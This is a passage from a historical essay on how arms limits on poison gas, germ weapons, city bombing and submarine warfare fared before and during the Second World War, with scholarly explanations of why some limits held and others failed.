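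Japanese forces destroyed their files at the surrender. Surviving records of gas weapons sent overseas cover only 1937 to 1941, according to *Disposing of Japan's World War II Poison Gas in China*. A historian later found a 100-page report in which a Japanese gas unit in Shanxi province described its own use of gas, China Daily reported. General Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that he had allowed only irritants such as tear gas, which he said police used everywhere. Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor at the Tokyo war crimes trial, gathered witnesses to show otherwise. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service worked against the charge, and the prosecution dropped it.

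Japan's germ attacks were easier to deny than its gas attacks. Ishii Shirō, an army doctor, ran Unit 731, a research centre near Harbin in Manchuria where his staff killed about 3,000 prisoners in experiments. The Japanese also spread plague in Ningbo and other Chinese cities, and disguised the outbreaks as natural ones. When China reported the attacks to its allies in 1942, British and American experts did not believe the reports. David Sutton, an American prosecutor, interviewed public health doctors who had reported on the outbreaks, but none had seen the air attacks, and he concluded that the evidence would not support a charge. American military intelligence, which wanted Ishii's research, later helped to protect him and his colleagues from prosecution. Unlike soldiers in a gas attack, people in a city with plague may not know that anyone has attacked them, so a ban on using germs is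 much harder to verify than a ban on using gas.

Japan was more careful with gas where it feared retaliation. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army in southern China use gas. When Japanese troops entered southern Indochina a year later, the army's chief of staff expressly forbade them to use it. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) suggests that he and the emperor did not want to provoke Western countries that could retaliate.

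### Stocks and early campaigns

Germany and Britain both reaffirmed the Protocol in September 1939. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) that each main belligerent suspected the others of planning to start gas warfare, but none was ready to do so. Their stocks became large enough to make gas warfare a serious option only in 1941 or 1942. SIPRI puts the largest wartime stocks at 135,000 tons for the United States, about 70,000 for Germany, 35,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan. It has no reliable figure for the Soviet Union.

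In the early campaigns, which Germany was winning, gas did not suit its way of fighting. The army relied on fast columns of tanks, and gas would have contaminated the ground ahead of them and added to the supplies they needed. The army also did not have enough protective equipment to fight in gas. The German general Ochsner, whose account SIPRI often quotes, gave these as the reasons for not using gas against the Soviet Union in 1941.

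The Soviet army had more to gain, because gas might have slowed the invasion. Colonel V. V. Pozdnyakov, who commanded an army corps's chemical service until the Germans captured him in 1942, said the army held back because the Germans had overrun the forward stores, discipline had broken down, and German retaliation would have made the disorder worse. Soviet commanders reportedly even stopped their chemical troops from laying smoke screens, in case Germany took the smoke as an excuse to use gas.

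In the summer of 1940 Britain expected an invasion and had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas, which SIPRI thinks would have been enough to use against the first troops ashore. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* says that Churchill, the new prime minister, wanted Britain to be willing to use gas first, and that this appalled many of his military chiefs. But the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his instruction of 28 September: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". Both accounts may be right, because the instruction concerned gas attacks on German civilians, not on soldiers landing in England. SIPRI doubts that either opinion in neutral countries or the threat of German retaliation would have stopped a government in such danger from using gas. The invasion never came, so Britain did not have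 to decide.

### Threats and a false alarm

In May 1942, after Stalin warned that Germany might use gas, Churchill announced that Britain would treat a gas attack on Soviet forces as an attack on itself and would retaliate from the air. In June President Roosevelt made a similar threat to Japan over its attacks in China. A year later he promised that the United States would never use gas first. In April 1943 Churchill offered Stalin a new warning because of a rumour from Spain, according to a telegram in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

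Governments that made such threats had to know whether an enemy had used gas. In May 1943 two members of parliament asked Churchill to let neutral observers confirm any attack before Britain retaliated. According to Hansard (1943), he replied that the government would first have to be convinced that the enemy had used gas, but he turned down the request.

A mistake could have led to gas warfare. In October 1943 a British raid started a fire in Kassel that killed more than 5,000 people, most of them through fumes and lack of oxygen. The colours of the bodies made German officials suspect poison gas, and they began preparing to retaliate before post-mortems ruled it out. The experts at Washington had expected this kind of confusion on the battlefield, but the most dangerous case followed an air raid on a city.

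### Normandy, London and Berlin, 1944–1945

Both sides thought that gas would do the most damage if used against an Allied landing in France. Rear-Admiral Anthony Buzzard, one of the British planners who considered starting gas warfare in 1943, recalled that they decided against it because gas would not have been decisive in the bombing of Germany, whereas German gas would have been decisive on the Normandy beaches. When Churchill proposed cutting the workforce that made gas weapons, the Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare persuaded him to wait until after the landings.

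Ochsner agreed that gas offered Germany good prospects in Normandy. Germany didn't use it mainly because of the threat to German cities. The Allies controlled the air and planned to answer a gas attack within forty-eight hours with two raids, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. Millions of German civilians had no gas masks. The German army also had too few masks for its horses, on which it depended heavily.

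A week after the landings, German flying bombs began to hit London. British officials discussed using gas on the launching sites, but this would have taken aircraft away from the fighting in France, and General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, firmly opposed it. On 6 July Churchill wrote to General Ismay, his chief staff officer, that it might be several weeks "before I ask you to drench Germany with poison gas". He wanted the idea "studied in cold blood by sensible people". He argued that Germany had held back only because it feared retaliation, and that using gas would therefore be to Britain's advantage.

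*Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) reports that the reply of 26 July left out moral questions and concluded on military grounds that starting gas warfare would do more harm than good. Churchill wrote three days later that he was "not at all convinced", but he gave way. R. V. Jones, a British intelligence officer, later said he had been at the committee meeting that dissuaded Churchill (The Press' *Churchill considered using poison gas* (1988)).

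Germany had developed nerve gases, which the Allies did not have. In autumn 1944 three senior Nazis, Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, urged Hitler to use them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that he had argued against it and diverted raw materials from the gas factories. Speer was on trial and had good reason to describe himself as a restraining influence. But he made the same military argument as Ochsner, that Allied bombers would bring catastrophe on unprotected German cities. Speer also recalled Hitler suggesting at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance. None of the generals spoke in support, and Hitler dropped the subject. Goebbels tried again after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945.

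German leaders' fear was partly of Allied nerve gases, which did not exist. They could not believe that the Allies had failed to discover nerve gases too. The Allies did not confirm that Germany had nerve gases until they captured some in April 1945.

### The invasion of Japan

The United States came closest to deliberately deciding to use gas first. It planned to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, in November 1945, and expected Japanese soldiers to defend caves to the death. Several earlier restraints no longer applied. Roosevelt, who hated gas, had died in April. Germany had surrendered, so it could no longer retaliate against Britain. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, later said that British fear of such an attack was the main reason the United States had not used gas against Japan. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* likewise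 links American policy closely to the alliance. Neither Japan nor the United States was a party to the Protocol. In a June 1945 poll, 40 per cent of respondents favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered more gas weapons in June 1945 but never seriously debated using them first, and they did not ask President Truman to authorise it. The Pacific bases held about a fifth of the gas bombs that planners wanted for the first month, because commanders there had not wanted to give up shipping space for them. Making more would have taken bomb casings from the incendiary programme, which had already burned much of Tokyo. American intelligence also overestimated Japan's gas stocks and feared gas attacks on civilians in China and Korea. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, objected in principle and had said that gas would "violate every Christian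 ethic I have ever heard of". The atomic bomb test on 16 July then gave the United States a more powerful weapon.

### Retaliation, reluctance and the norm

The simplest explanation is fear of retaliation. The main cases fit it better than they fit the parties' legal obligations.

| User and target | Did the Protocol bind both? | Could the target or its allies reply with gas? | Did the user employ gas? |
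|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia | Yes | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| Japan against China | No | China could not; the United States threatened to | Yes, repeatedly |
| Japan against the United States | No | Yes | A few local incidents |
| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | No | Less than the Americans believed | No |

Japan is the clearest comparison, because the same army used gas against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind and avoided using it against one that could. Tojo told his interrogators that gas would have been "disastrous for Japan" because of American industry. In 1944 the Japanese withdrew their gas stocks from forward areas in the Pacific.

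Threats on behalf of others worked less well. Japan kept using gas in China after both of Roosevelt's warnings. The United States did not retaliate, even after two American officers examined casualties near Hengyang in June 1944. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* describes a more extreme case. In September 1944 a small group called the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the Joint Chiefs to threaten gas attacks unless Germany stopped killing Jews with gas. The chiefs' advisers thought that the killing would continue anyway and that carrying out the threat would start a gas war. Moon concludes that the Allied promise covered members of the military coalition, in which the Jews of occupied Europe had no government.

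Richard Price, a political scientist, offers a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He asks why governments treated gas as a separate kind of weapon when they accepted equally terrible retaliation with ordinary bombs. He argues that people had come to see gas as illegitimate, but that the taboo was weaker against peoples whom the attacker considered less civilised. The gas attacks in Ethiopia and China fit this argument as well as they fit deterrence. Germany's war against Soviet partisans helps to distinguish the two explanations. The Nazis considered Slavs inferior, and the partisans had no gas of their own. Ochsner wrote that gas would have worked against partisans hiding in caves and bunkers, but that the high command refused to use it because the Allies might then use it on every front. If Ochsner's account is right, fear of retaliation protected the partisans when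 the taboo might not have.

Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for the early war, when stocks were small, and for 1945, when Japan could do little to the United States. *Chemical Warfare* (Brown, 1968) studied American policy from 1919 and concluded that the threat of retaliation mattered less than the armed forces' failure to accept gas as a normal weapon. Gas was "too technologically demanding and psychologically disquieting" for most officers. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* also emphasises the culture of military organisations, which prepare for the kind of war they prefer to fight. Germany's tank campaigns and the American commanders' reluctance to ship gas both support this view. The same view explains much of the poor readiness, since officers who disliked gas did not press for the necessary stocks and training.

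Leaders' personal feelings explain less. Roosevelt's aversion kept first use off the American agenda, but the United States did not decide to use gas after he died. Hitler, who was injured by British gas in 1918, reportedly disliked gas as a weapon, yet his government murdered enormous numbers of people with it. Churchill wanted to use gas in the war, but his advisers stopped him.

SIPRI judged that the Protocol's ban had almost no direct influence on wartime decisions, but that it had helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon before the war. This prewar effect is the most plausible case for the norm. The norm made gas politically controversial, so heads of government rather than field commanders decided whether to use it, and public promises such as Roosevelt's were awkward to reverse. But it is hard to say how much of the officers' reluctance came from the norm, because they also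 had practical reasons to dislike a weapon that depended on the weather and complicated supply. The American army neglected gas too, although the United States had not joined the Protocol, so any influence must have come from wider opinion as well as from the treaty.

### Did the ban advertise germ weapons?

According to an often-repeated story, Ishii became interested in germ warfare when he read about the Geneva Protocol and decided that a weapon worth banning must be effective. If the story is true, the ban on germ weapons, the most forward-looking part of the treaty, helped to inspire their worst use.

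The story may be true of Ishii, but it does not explain why the Japanese army gave him money, staff and prisoners. The army already had doctors working on unconventional weapons. Koizumi Chikahiko had led gas research at the Army Medical College since 1915, ten years before the Protocol, and the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi calls him an originator of the germ programme as well. *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (Geissler and Moon, 1999) dates France's germ programme from 1919, also before the Protocol.

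Most of the other programmes were small until the war, and they grew because governments suspected one another. Britain set up a germ warfare unit in 1940, Canada also took an early lead, and the United States began research in 1941. Germany created a dedicated research centre only in 1943, after Hitler had reportedly suppressed earlier work. In 1942 the Germans sent a million doses of plague vaccine towards Stalingrad because they had learned that Soviet troops were immune. False reports that German missiles would carry germs were a large part of why the American programme expanded in 1944. The Protocol allowed all this research and gave governments no way to check on their rivals, which probably encouraged more programmes than the publicity did.

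The ban also gets little credit for the major powers, apart from Japan, not using germ weapons in the war. According to SIPRI, no country seems to have produced a germ weapon clearly better than existing weapons by 1945, and armies that were reluctant to use gas found disease even less attractive.

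## Bombing and submarine warfare, 1936–1945

In the Second World War, governments that did not use gas against each other still bombed each other's cities and sank each other's merchant ships without warning. Governments had tried to limit what airmen and submarine commanders could attack, and how, but no agreement in force between these countries banned bombers or submarines themselves.

### Principles without a treaty

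On 26 April 1937 German and Italian aircraft fighting for General Franco's rebels in Spain destroyed most of the Basque town of Guernica. Larger raids followed. According to figures that a member of parliament gave the House of Commons in June 1938, Japanese aircraft had raided Canton twelve times in fourteen days and killed an estimated 3,000 civilians, while Franco's bombers had killed 378 people at Alicante and caused 500 casualties in the small town of Granollers, where the British minister at Barcelona reported no military objectives (Airminded, *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III*, 2011). Philip Noel-Baker, by then in parliament, argued that the attackers were bombing civilians deliberately. He said in a speech that the rebels had threatened to bomb Barcelona every three hours until it surrendered (Airminded, *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — I*, 2011).

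The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, replied that existing law already gave three principles for bombing, though Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — II* quotes him admitting that the old laws "do not entirely meet the case". At Britain's suggestion, the League's Assembly adopted the principles that September. The principles made it illegal to bomb civilians intentionally, required airmen to aim at military objectives they could identify, and forbade attacks that would hit nearby civilians through negligence. In March 1939 a minister told parliament that practical steps to get the principles observed were still under consideration, according to Hansard (1939).

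British planners had doubts about such rules. *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* quotes a defence committee paper of March 1938 on the "grave dangers" for Britain of limits an enemy could easily violate. Yet under Britain's own prewar instructions, it was "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target that the crew knew was there but could not locate precisely. Germany had left the League in 1933, but its air-war rules repeated the League's principle on negligence almost word for word. The two air forces therefore entered the war with similar rules on paper.

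### Roosevelt's appeal and the bombing of Poland

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents did the same (Roosevelt, 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). Britain and France accepted, and France promised "to do everything in its power" to spare civilians (State Department, 1939). Hitler endorsed the request "unconditionally" but added that enemy air forces must follow the same rule.

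Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* records that Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, read out Hitler's answer in the House of Lords, along with a German promise to observe the Geneva Protocol on gas. Germany had made both promises, on bombing and on gas, conditional on the enemy's behaviour. A peer asked whether the bombing promise covered every front, including Poland, and Halifax said he saw nothing in the wording to limit it.

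German aircraft bombed Polish towns from the start of the war. In a message of 15 September, the American ambassador to Poland found it hard to see many of the raids as anything but deliberate terror (Biddle (1939), *The Minister in Rumania (Gunther) to the Secretary of State*). In mid-September the German high command blamed the Poles for telling civilians to resist, and announced that it would use every available means to break civilian resistance in towns (Kirk (1939), *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). On 18 September the American president told his Polish counterpart that he was "deeply shocked" (Roosevelt (1939), *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*).

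Germany also had a legal argument, because the Hague rules of 1907 protected undefended towns and Warsaw had defences. Scharre and Lamberth think Poland's inability to retaliate probably mattered more. Poland's air force made only one attack on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau.

### From military targets to cities

Both sides were much more careful in the west. Hitler initially forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German warships but not targets on land, partly for practical reasons. In April 1940 Air Marshal Richard Peirse, the deputy head of the RAF, estimated that Germany could deliver four times Britain's weight of attack. He thought it foolish to provoke a bombing war unless British bombers could be expected to achieve decisive results.

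On 10 May Germany invaded the Low Countries and France. Four days later its bombers hit Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. On 15 May the British War Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine, and that night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. In *The Road to Total War*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sallagar (1969) regards this decision as the last clear line the British crossed. Bomber Command no longer had to keep to purely military objectives and could attack targets "as closely related as possible" to them, which could mean almost any useful industry. Rotterdam made the decision easier but was not the only cause, since the British and French governments had agreed in April to bomb the Ruhr if Germany invaded the Low Countries.

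Neither side yet intended to attack civilians in the other's cities. In June the British Air Staff told Bomber Command that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". Hermann Göring told the German air force, which he commanded, to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths in Britain, and Hitler reserved for himself any decision to order terror raids as reprisals.

On the night of 24 August several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Hitler publicly threatened to "eradicate" British cities, and on 7 September the German air force began its mass attacks on London. Scharre and Lamberth treat the navigational error as the point where restraint collapsed. Sallagar thinks Germany would have attacked London anyway and used the Berlin raids as an excuse. By late August Hitler had repeatedly postponed the invasion of England,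 and cancelling it openly would have hurt his prestige. On this account, destroying London would let him drop the invasion without losing prestige, and might make Britain give up. The error probably affected when Germany attacked London more than whether it did.

British policy changed in smaller steps. Churchill suggested scattering bombs as widely as possible over German cities. Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, proposed naming twenty German towns and answering each indiscriminate German raid with an attack on one of them. He said crews could instead aim at military targets in the towns, knowing that the "normal spread" of the bombs would devastate the rest. The Air Staff still preferred precise targets, but Portal became head of the RAF in October.

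A draft order that month told Bomber Command to choose towns partly for the "military objectives" they contained, but someone crossed out the word "military". The final order, of 30 October, made oil plants the first choice in good conditions. Otherwise crews were to attack towns, start fires and then bomb the fires to keep firemen away. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Morality of British area bombing*, says the British first made a city itself the target in the raid on Mannheim on 16 December 1940, a month after a devastating German attack on Coventry.

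### What night bombers could hit

Anger over Coventry and London helps explain these orders, but so does the RAF's difficulty in finding targets at night. German fighters shot down too many bombers on long daylight raids, so the RAF flew mainly at night, when crews often could not find a factory or even the right town. In July 1940 Portal warned that average crews could reliably find only three of the ten aircraft plants and depots on his list, even by moonlight. Most of the ten were in thinly populated country, so bombs that missed would hit nothing useful. This was an argument for choosing targets inside towns, where a miss would still do damage.

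Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged a check on the crews' reports. David Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 photographs taken from night bombers in June and July 1941 with the positions the crews had claimed. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
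| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| All targets, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| All targets, no moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft sent out never claimed to have attacked, so only two in nine of the total force came within five miles of their targets. Even that was a generous test, because a circle with a radius of five miles covers about 78 square miles. If bombs fell evenly across it, a factory covering a quarter of a square mile would receive about one in 300 of them.

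Bomber Command objected to the findings. One senior officer said the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led the command, believed the cameras went to the best crews. Also, nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. But Peirse, who had succeeded Portal at Bomber Command, had estimated in October 1940 that only one in three aircraft found the target on short flights and one in five on long ones. Portal thought Butt's figures might be far off, but agreed that finding targets at night was perhaps the RAF's greatest operational problem.

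The Air Staff then planned for the inaccuracy. It estimated that the Coventry raid had dropped one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants and cut the city's activity by 63 per cent, and that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery. Six raids on each of 43 German towns, with a combined population of 15 million, over six months would require 18,750 tons on target each month (15,000,000 ÷ 800). If only a quarter of the aircraft found the target, the force would have to carry 75,000 tons a month. A squadron of sixteen aircraft could carry 300 tons a month, so Britain would need 250 squadrons, or 4,000 heavy bombers. Under the prewar instructions, crews that could not locate their target were not supposed to bomb the area around it, but this plan made up for missed targets by adding bombers.

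Churchill doubted that bombing alone would win the war. In September 1941 he told Portal that the most one could promise was "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance". He also recalled how badly the Air Staff's forecasts had misled ministers before the war. The government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties (250,000 in the version he later published) and had never needed more than 6,000. Much of the fear behind the disarmament talks of 1932 had rested on similar forecasts.

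Bomber production continued, and in February 1942 a new directive told Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population" (quoted in *Area bombing*), especially that of industrial workers. Sallagar says the directive formally approved what crews were already doing. Better equipment did not quickly allow crews to return to precise targets. The official history published by the Government of Canada reports that even an accurate reading from Gee, a radio navigation aid, placed a crew only within an area three to four miles long. When 69 aircraft bombed Cologne using Gee alone that April, some bombs fell ten miles away.

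The RAF could always have obeyed the League's principles by not bombing when crews could not identify a military target. The Allies kept stricter bombing rules for occupied countries throughout the war, although their aircraft were no more accurate there. But obeying the principles over Germany would have meant giving up most of the bombing campaign. After the fall of France, bombing was almost the only way Britain could attack Germany directly, and in July 1941 its military chiefs called it the new weapon "on which we must principally depend".

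### Did fear of reprisal restrain Hitler?

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, state that Hitler at first spared British cities because he feared Britain would retaliate in kind. Some evidence supports this. His early orders told the air force not to provoke an air war, his answer to Roosevelt was conditional on reciprocity, and he bombed Poland, which could not hit back.

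But fear of reprisal does not explain well why Hitler delayed the full assault on London until September 1940. British aircraft had begun bombing the Ruhr on 15 May, and if he had been held back mainly by fear of attacks on German cities, he had less reason to wait once they started. Sallagar offers other reasons for the delay. Germany had no good bases for a heavy attack on Britain until it captured airfields in the Low Countries and France. Hitler also regarded terror bombing as a final blow against an already beaten enemy. Most importantly, he hoped that Britain would make peace after France fell. These reasons explain why he waited through the summer and why he attacked London when no peace came. Fear probably contributed to his caution in 1939, but the evidence that it restrained the British is clearer, since Peirse gave it as a reason at the time.

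### The submarine commander's problem

The submarine rules had stronger legal standing than the principles on bombing. Germany, Britain and the United States had all accepted the 1936 protocol. It required a commander to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship, unless it resisted or persistently refused to stop.

A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target for an armed merchant ship. An unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position to summon warships or aircraft, and a ship in convoy already had escorts. Britain encouraged all three defences. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, quote a 1938 British handbook that allowed merchant ships to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning. The Admiralty later told captains that Germany had adopted such a policy.

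At the Washington conference in 1922, an Italian delegate suggested defining the term "merchant ship", which might have settled whether the rules protected armed merchant ships. Elihu Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only weaken it.

Germany at first tried to follow the rules. Its prize regulations, which governed the capture of merchant ships, included the London requirements, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. But on the first day of the war with Britain, a German submarine violated its orders by sinking the British liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany then quickly changed its orders.

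| Date | Order |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | Germany tells its submarines to follow the rules on warning merchant ships |
| 21 September 1939 | Germany allows attacks on any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 1 October 1939 | Britain announces that its merchant ships have orders to ram submarines if they can |
| 17 October 1939 | Germany orders attacks on all enemy merchant ships without warning |
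| 18 January 1940 | Germany allows secret sinkings near enemy coasts where it can blame mines, except of ships from four neutral countries |
| 8 May 1940 | Britain announces orders to sink vessels in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway |
| 7 December 1941 | The United States orders unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan |

Germany took about six weeks to abandon the rules for enemy merchant ships, although at first it still exempted passenger liners from attack. The United States abandoned them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1922 an American advisory committee had predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that approved unlimited submarine warfare.

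### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The Nuremberg tribunal refused to convict him for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, put many in convoys and told them to report submarines and ram them. But it held that sinking neutral ships in declared war zones broke the protocol. The negotiators of the 1930s had known that Germany used such zones in the First World War, but they made no exception for them.

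Mallison and Mallison reply that this silence could equally mean the negotiators accepted war zones. The tribunal's reading is better, because a rule that protects merchant ships generally does not need to list every place where it applies. Mallison and Mallison's factual objection is stronger. From 1940 Britain denied port services to ships without a British warrant, so many neutral vessels worked for the Allied war effort and some sailed in Allied convoys. A submarine commander could not easily tell these ships from enemy ones.

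The tribunal also examined Dönitz's orders against rescuing survivors. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship *Laconia*, found that it carried about 1,800 Italian prisoners, and called other ships to help. Several submarines were towing lifeboats when an American aircraft attacked them. Dönitz then forbade rescues. The tribunal was not certain that he had ordered the killing of survivors, but it found that he had broken the protocol's rescue provisions. His lawyers argued that a submarine's safety took priority over rescue. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship.

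Dönitz received ten years in prison. The judges upheld the protocol as law and found that he had broken it, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches because the victors had broken the same rules. They cited the British order for the Skagerrak and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day at war.

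### Would a total ban have done better?

The rules on bombing and submarines allowed these weapons but required crews to decide whether each target was permitted, often in the dark or under threat of attack. The enemy could see only the result, so people in a bombed street could not tell whether the crew had aimed at their houses or missed a factory. Merchant captains had to assume that any submarine might attack without warning, and submarine commanders had to assume that any merchant ship might be armed. Each side could then describe its next step as a response to the other's actions. Germany had made its promises on both gas and bombing conditional on reciprocity, but a gas attack was much harder to mistake for an error of aim.

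Scharre and Lamberth therefore argue that "no gas" was easier to keep than a rule allowing some bombing. But a complete ban on bombers or submarines might have failed too. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having either, and Germany rebuilt both once the Allies stopped enforcing it. Both weapons also became more useful than gas to the countries that had them. Bombing was one of the few ways Britain could strike Germany after June 1940, and German submarines threatened the imports Britain needed to keep fighting.

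The objection is probably right about submarines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could have limited submarines to attacking warships, a clear rule that a commander could have followed. But Germany would have had to give up their main use against Britain, and it would hardly have done so for long. A clearer rule on bombing might have achieved a little more. If both sides had agreed not to bomb any land target in the other's home territory, German crews would have had no reason to be near London on 24 August 1940. But Germany would also have had to give up the attacks on British airfields that it considered necessary for an invasion, and Britain would have had to give up its attacks on the Ruhr. Each government was willing to spare the other's civilians for a time, but by that summer neither was willing to stop bombing the other's country.

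## Why some limits held and others failed

The naval powers kept their limits on capital ships until the end of 1936, and Germany and its main enemies fought the Second World War without using gas on one another's armies. But the German navy dropped the rules protecting enemy merchant ships six weeks into the war. Scholars have explained these differences by the strength of the rules, the habits of armed services, the traits of the weapons and the difficulty of checking compliance. Some study why governments reach agreements and others study why armed forces keep them, so their findings conflict less than they first appear.

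### Rules and military culture

Jeffrey Legro's article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares the limits on gas, bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships in the Second World War. Legro judges the strength of each rule by how precisely it separates permitted from forbidden acts, how long it has lasted and how widely governments accept it. He finds that the culture of the military service that would use the weapon is a better explanation of which rules states kept than the strength of the rules.

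Stronger rules did not always last longer. Nearly fifty states had accepted a written protocol on submarine warfare with no expiry date, while bombing was covered only by a League resolution and some conditional promises. Yet the submarine rules broke down sooner, and Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for about a year. On Legro's account, this was because the German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, whereas the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army.

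Military culture explains less when one service behaves differently towards different enemies. The Japanese army used gas in China but not against American troops, although its officers and doctrine were the same. The American navy also fits the argument poorly, because it had built its plans around a battle fleet yet ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor. Culture cannot explain why governments signed the naval treaties, since many admirals in Tokyo and Washington disliked them. It does more to explain why the treaties ended, because Japan left them after opponents of the treaty ratio had taken over its navy's senior posts.

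### Weapons that resist limits

The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof looked for traits that make a weapon easy or hard to restrict. Watts names six, according to Scharre and Lamberth: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether military doctors can treat its wounds, how far it upsets the existing order, and its notoriety. Effective and widely deployed weapons are hard to regulate. The record on novelty is mixed. Powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons, as Britain did when it tried to abolish submarines, but they rarely succeed.

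Crootof considers only outright bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they succeed. Bans are more likely to work against weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot spare civilians, and less likely to work against weapons that are useful or do something no other weapon can. A narrow, clear text helps, as does an earlier rule on the same weapon. Public campaigns may help but are not decisive. Success also depends on how many states support the ban and which ones.

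Both scholars rank effectiveness first, and both lists fit submarines and bombers well but battleships badly. In 1921 every major navy had battleships and considered them indispensable, so Watts's criteria would have predicted strong resistance to limits. Crootof's list does not cover the case, because the Washington treaty capped battleships without banning them. A government that accepts a cap gives up only some of its weapons, on condition that its rivals do the same.

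Scharre and Lamberth group these traits under desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on how much a government wants to keep the weapon compared with how much it wants to deny it to others, a wish that grows the more horrible the weapon seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it, whether others can check compliance, and how many states must agree. A limit is most likely to hold when both are high. Britain wanted to abolish submarines in 1922 and France did not, so that proposal failed on desirability. The later rules on attacking merchant ships had wide support but failed on feasibility, because a submarine that followed them put itself in danger.

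Scharre and Lamberth also argue that complete bans outlast rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The Washington treaty set detailed limits on tonnage, gun sizes and replacement schedules rather than a complete ban. They explain cases like this by arguing that states can live with complicated rules in peacetime because they are not under the pressures of war. They base this on the American–Soviet treaties, which also had the advantage of needing only two parties. The Washington treaty had five, so it is good evidence that peacetime was the more important condition.

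### The danger of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree not to arm, even when it would save them money, because inspectors who can see whether a state is complying may also see where it is weak. In their view, fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, since a government could open its territory and let the other side look.

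Their model has a state, B, that might arm and a rival, A, that watches it. Under an agreement B stays unarmed and A rewards it with better terms on whatever they are disputing. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what B would lose by cheating. B loses S, the largest reward A can offer, if A detects the attempt to arm or if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons would then be obvious. λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in any period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. On the right, G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying to build them. δ, which is below one, discounts future payoffs.

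If k is negligible, G is three times S, and an attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, A must catch at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If that chance doubles to one in five, A must catch half of them. A weapon that a state can produce quickly therefore needs closer watching than a battleship, which takes years to build.

A second condition is that inspection must not reveal too much. If state A learns enough from inspecting state B to make an attack or an arms race attractive, A may itself break the agreement, so B will refuse to let the inspectors in. No agreement is possible when A needs more openness than B can safely allow.

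Coe and Vaynman argue that the interwar powers limited warships but not armies or air forces because of the inspection each would have required. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was unnecessary for numbers of ships and sizes of guns, since "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Conscripts and airliners were harder to judge, because a government could quickly turn them to war. France wanted inspection of land and air forces, but Britain feared what inspectors would find. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised at Locarno to help defend France against German attack, and ministers worried that inspection would show that the promise was worth little. The Americans similarly feared that Japan would learn the state of their defences in the Philippines.

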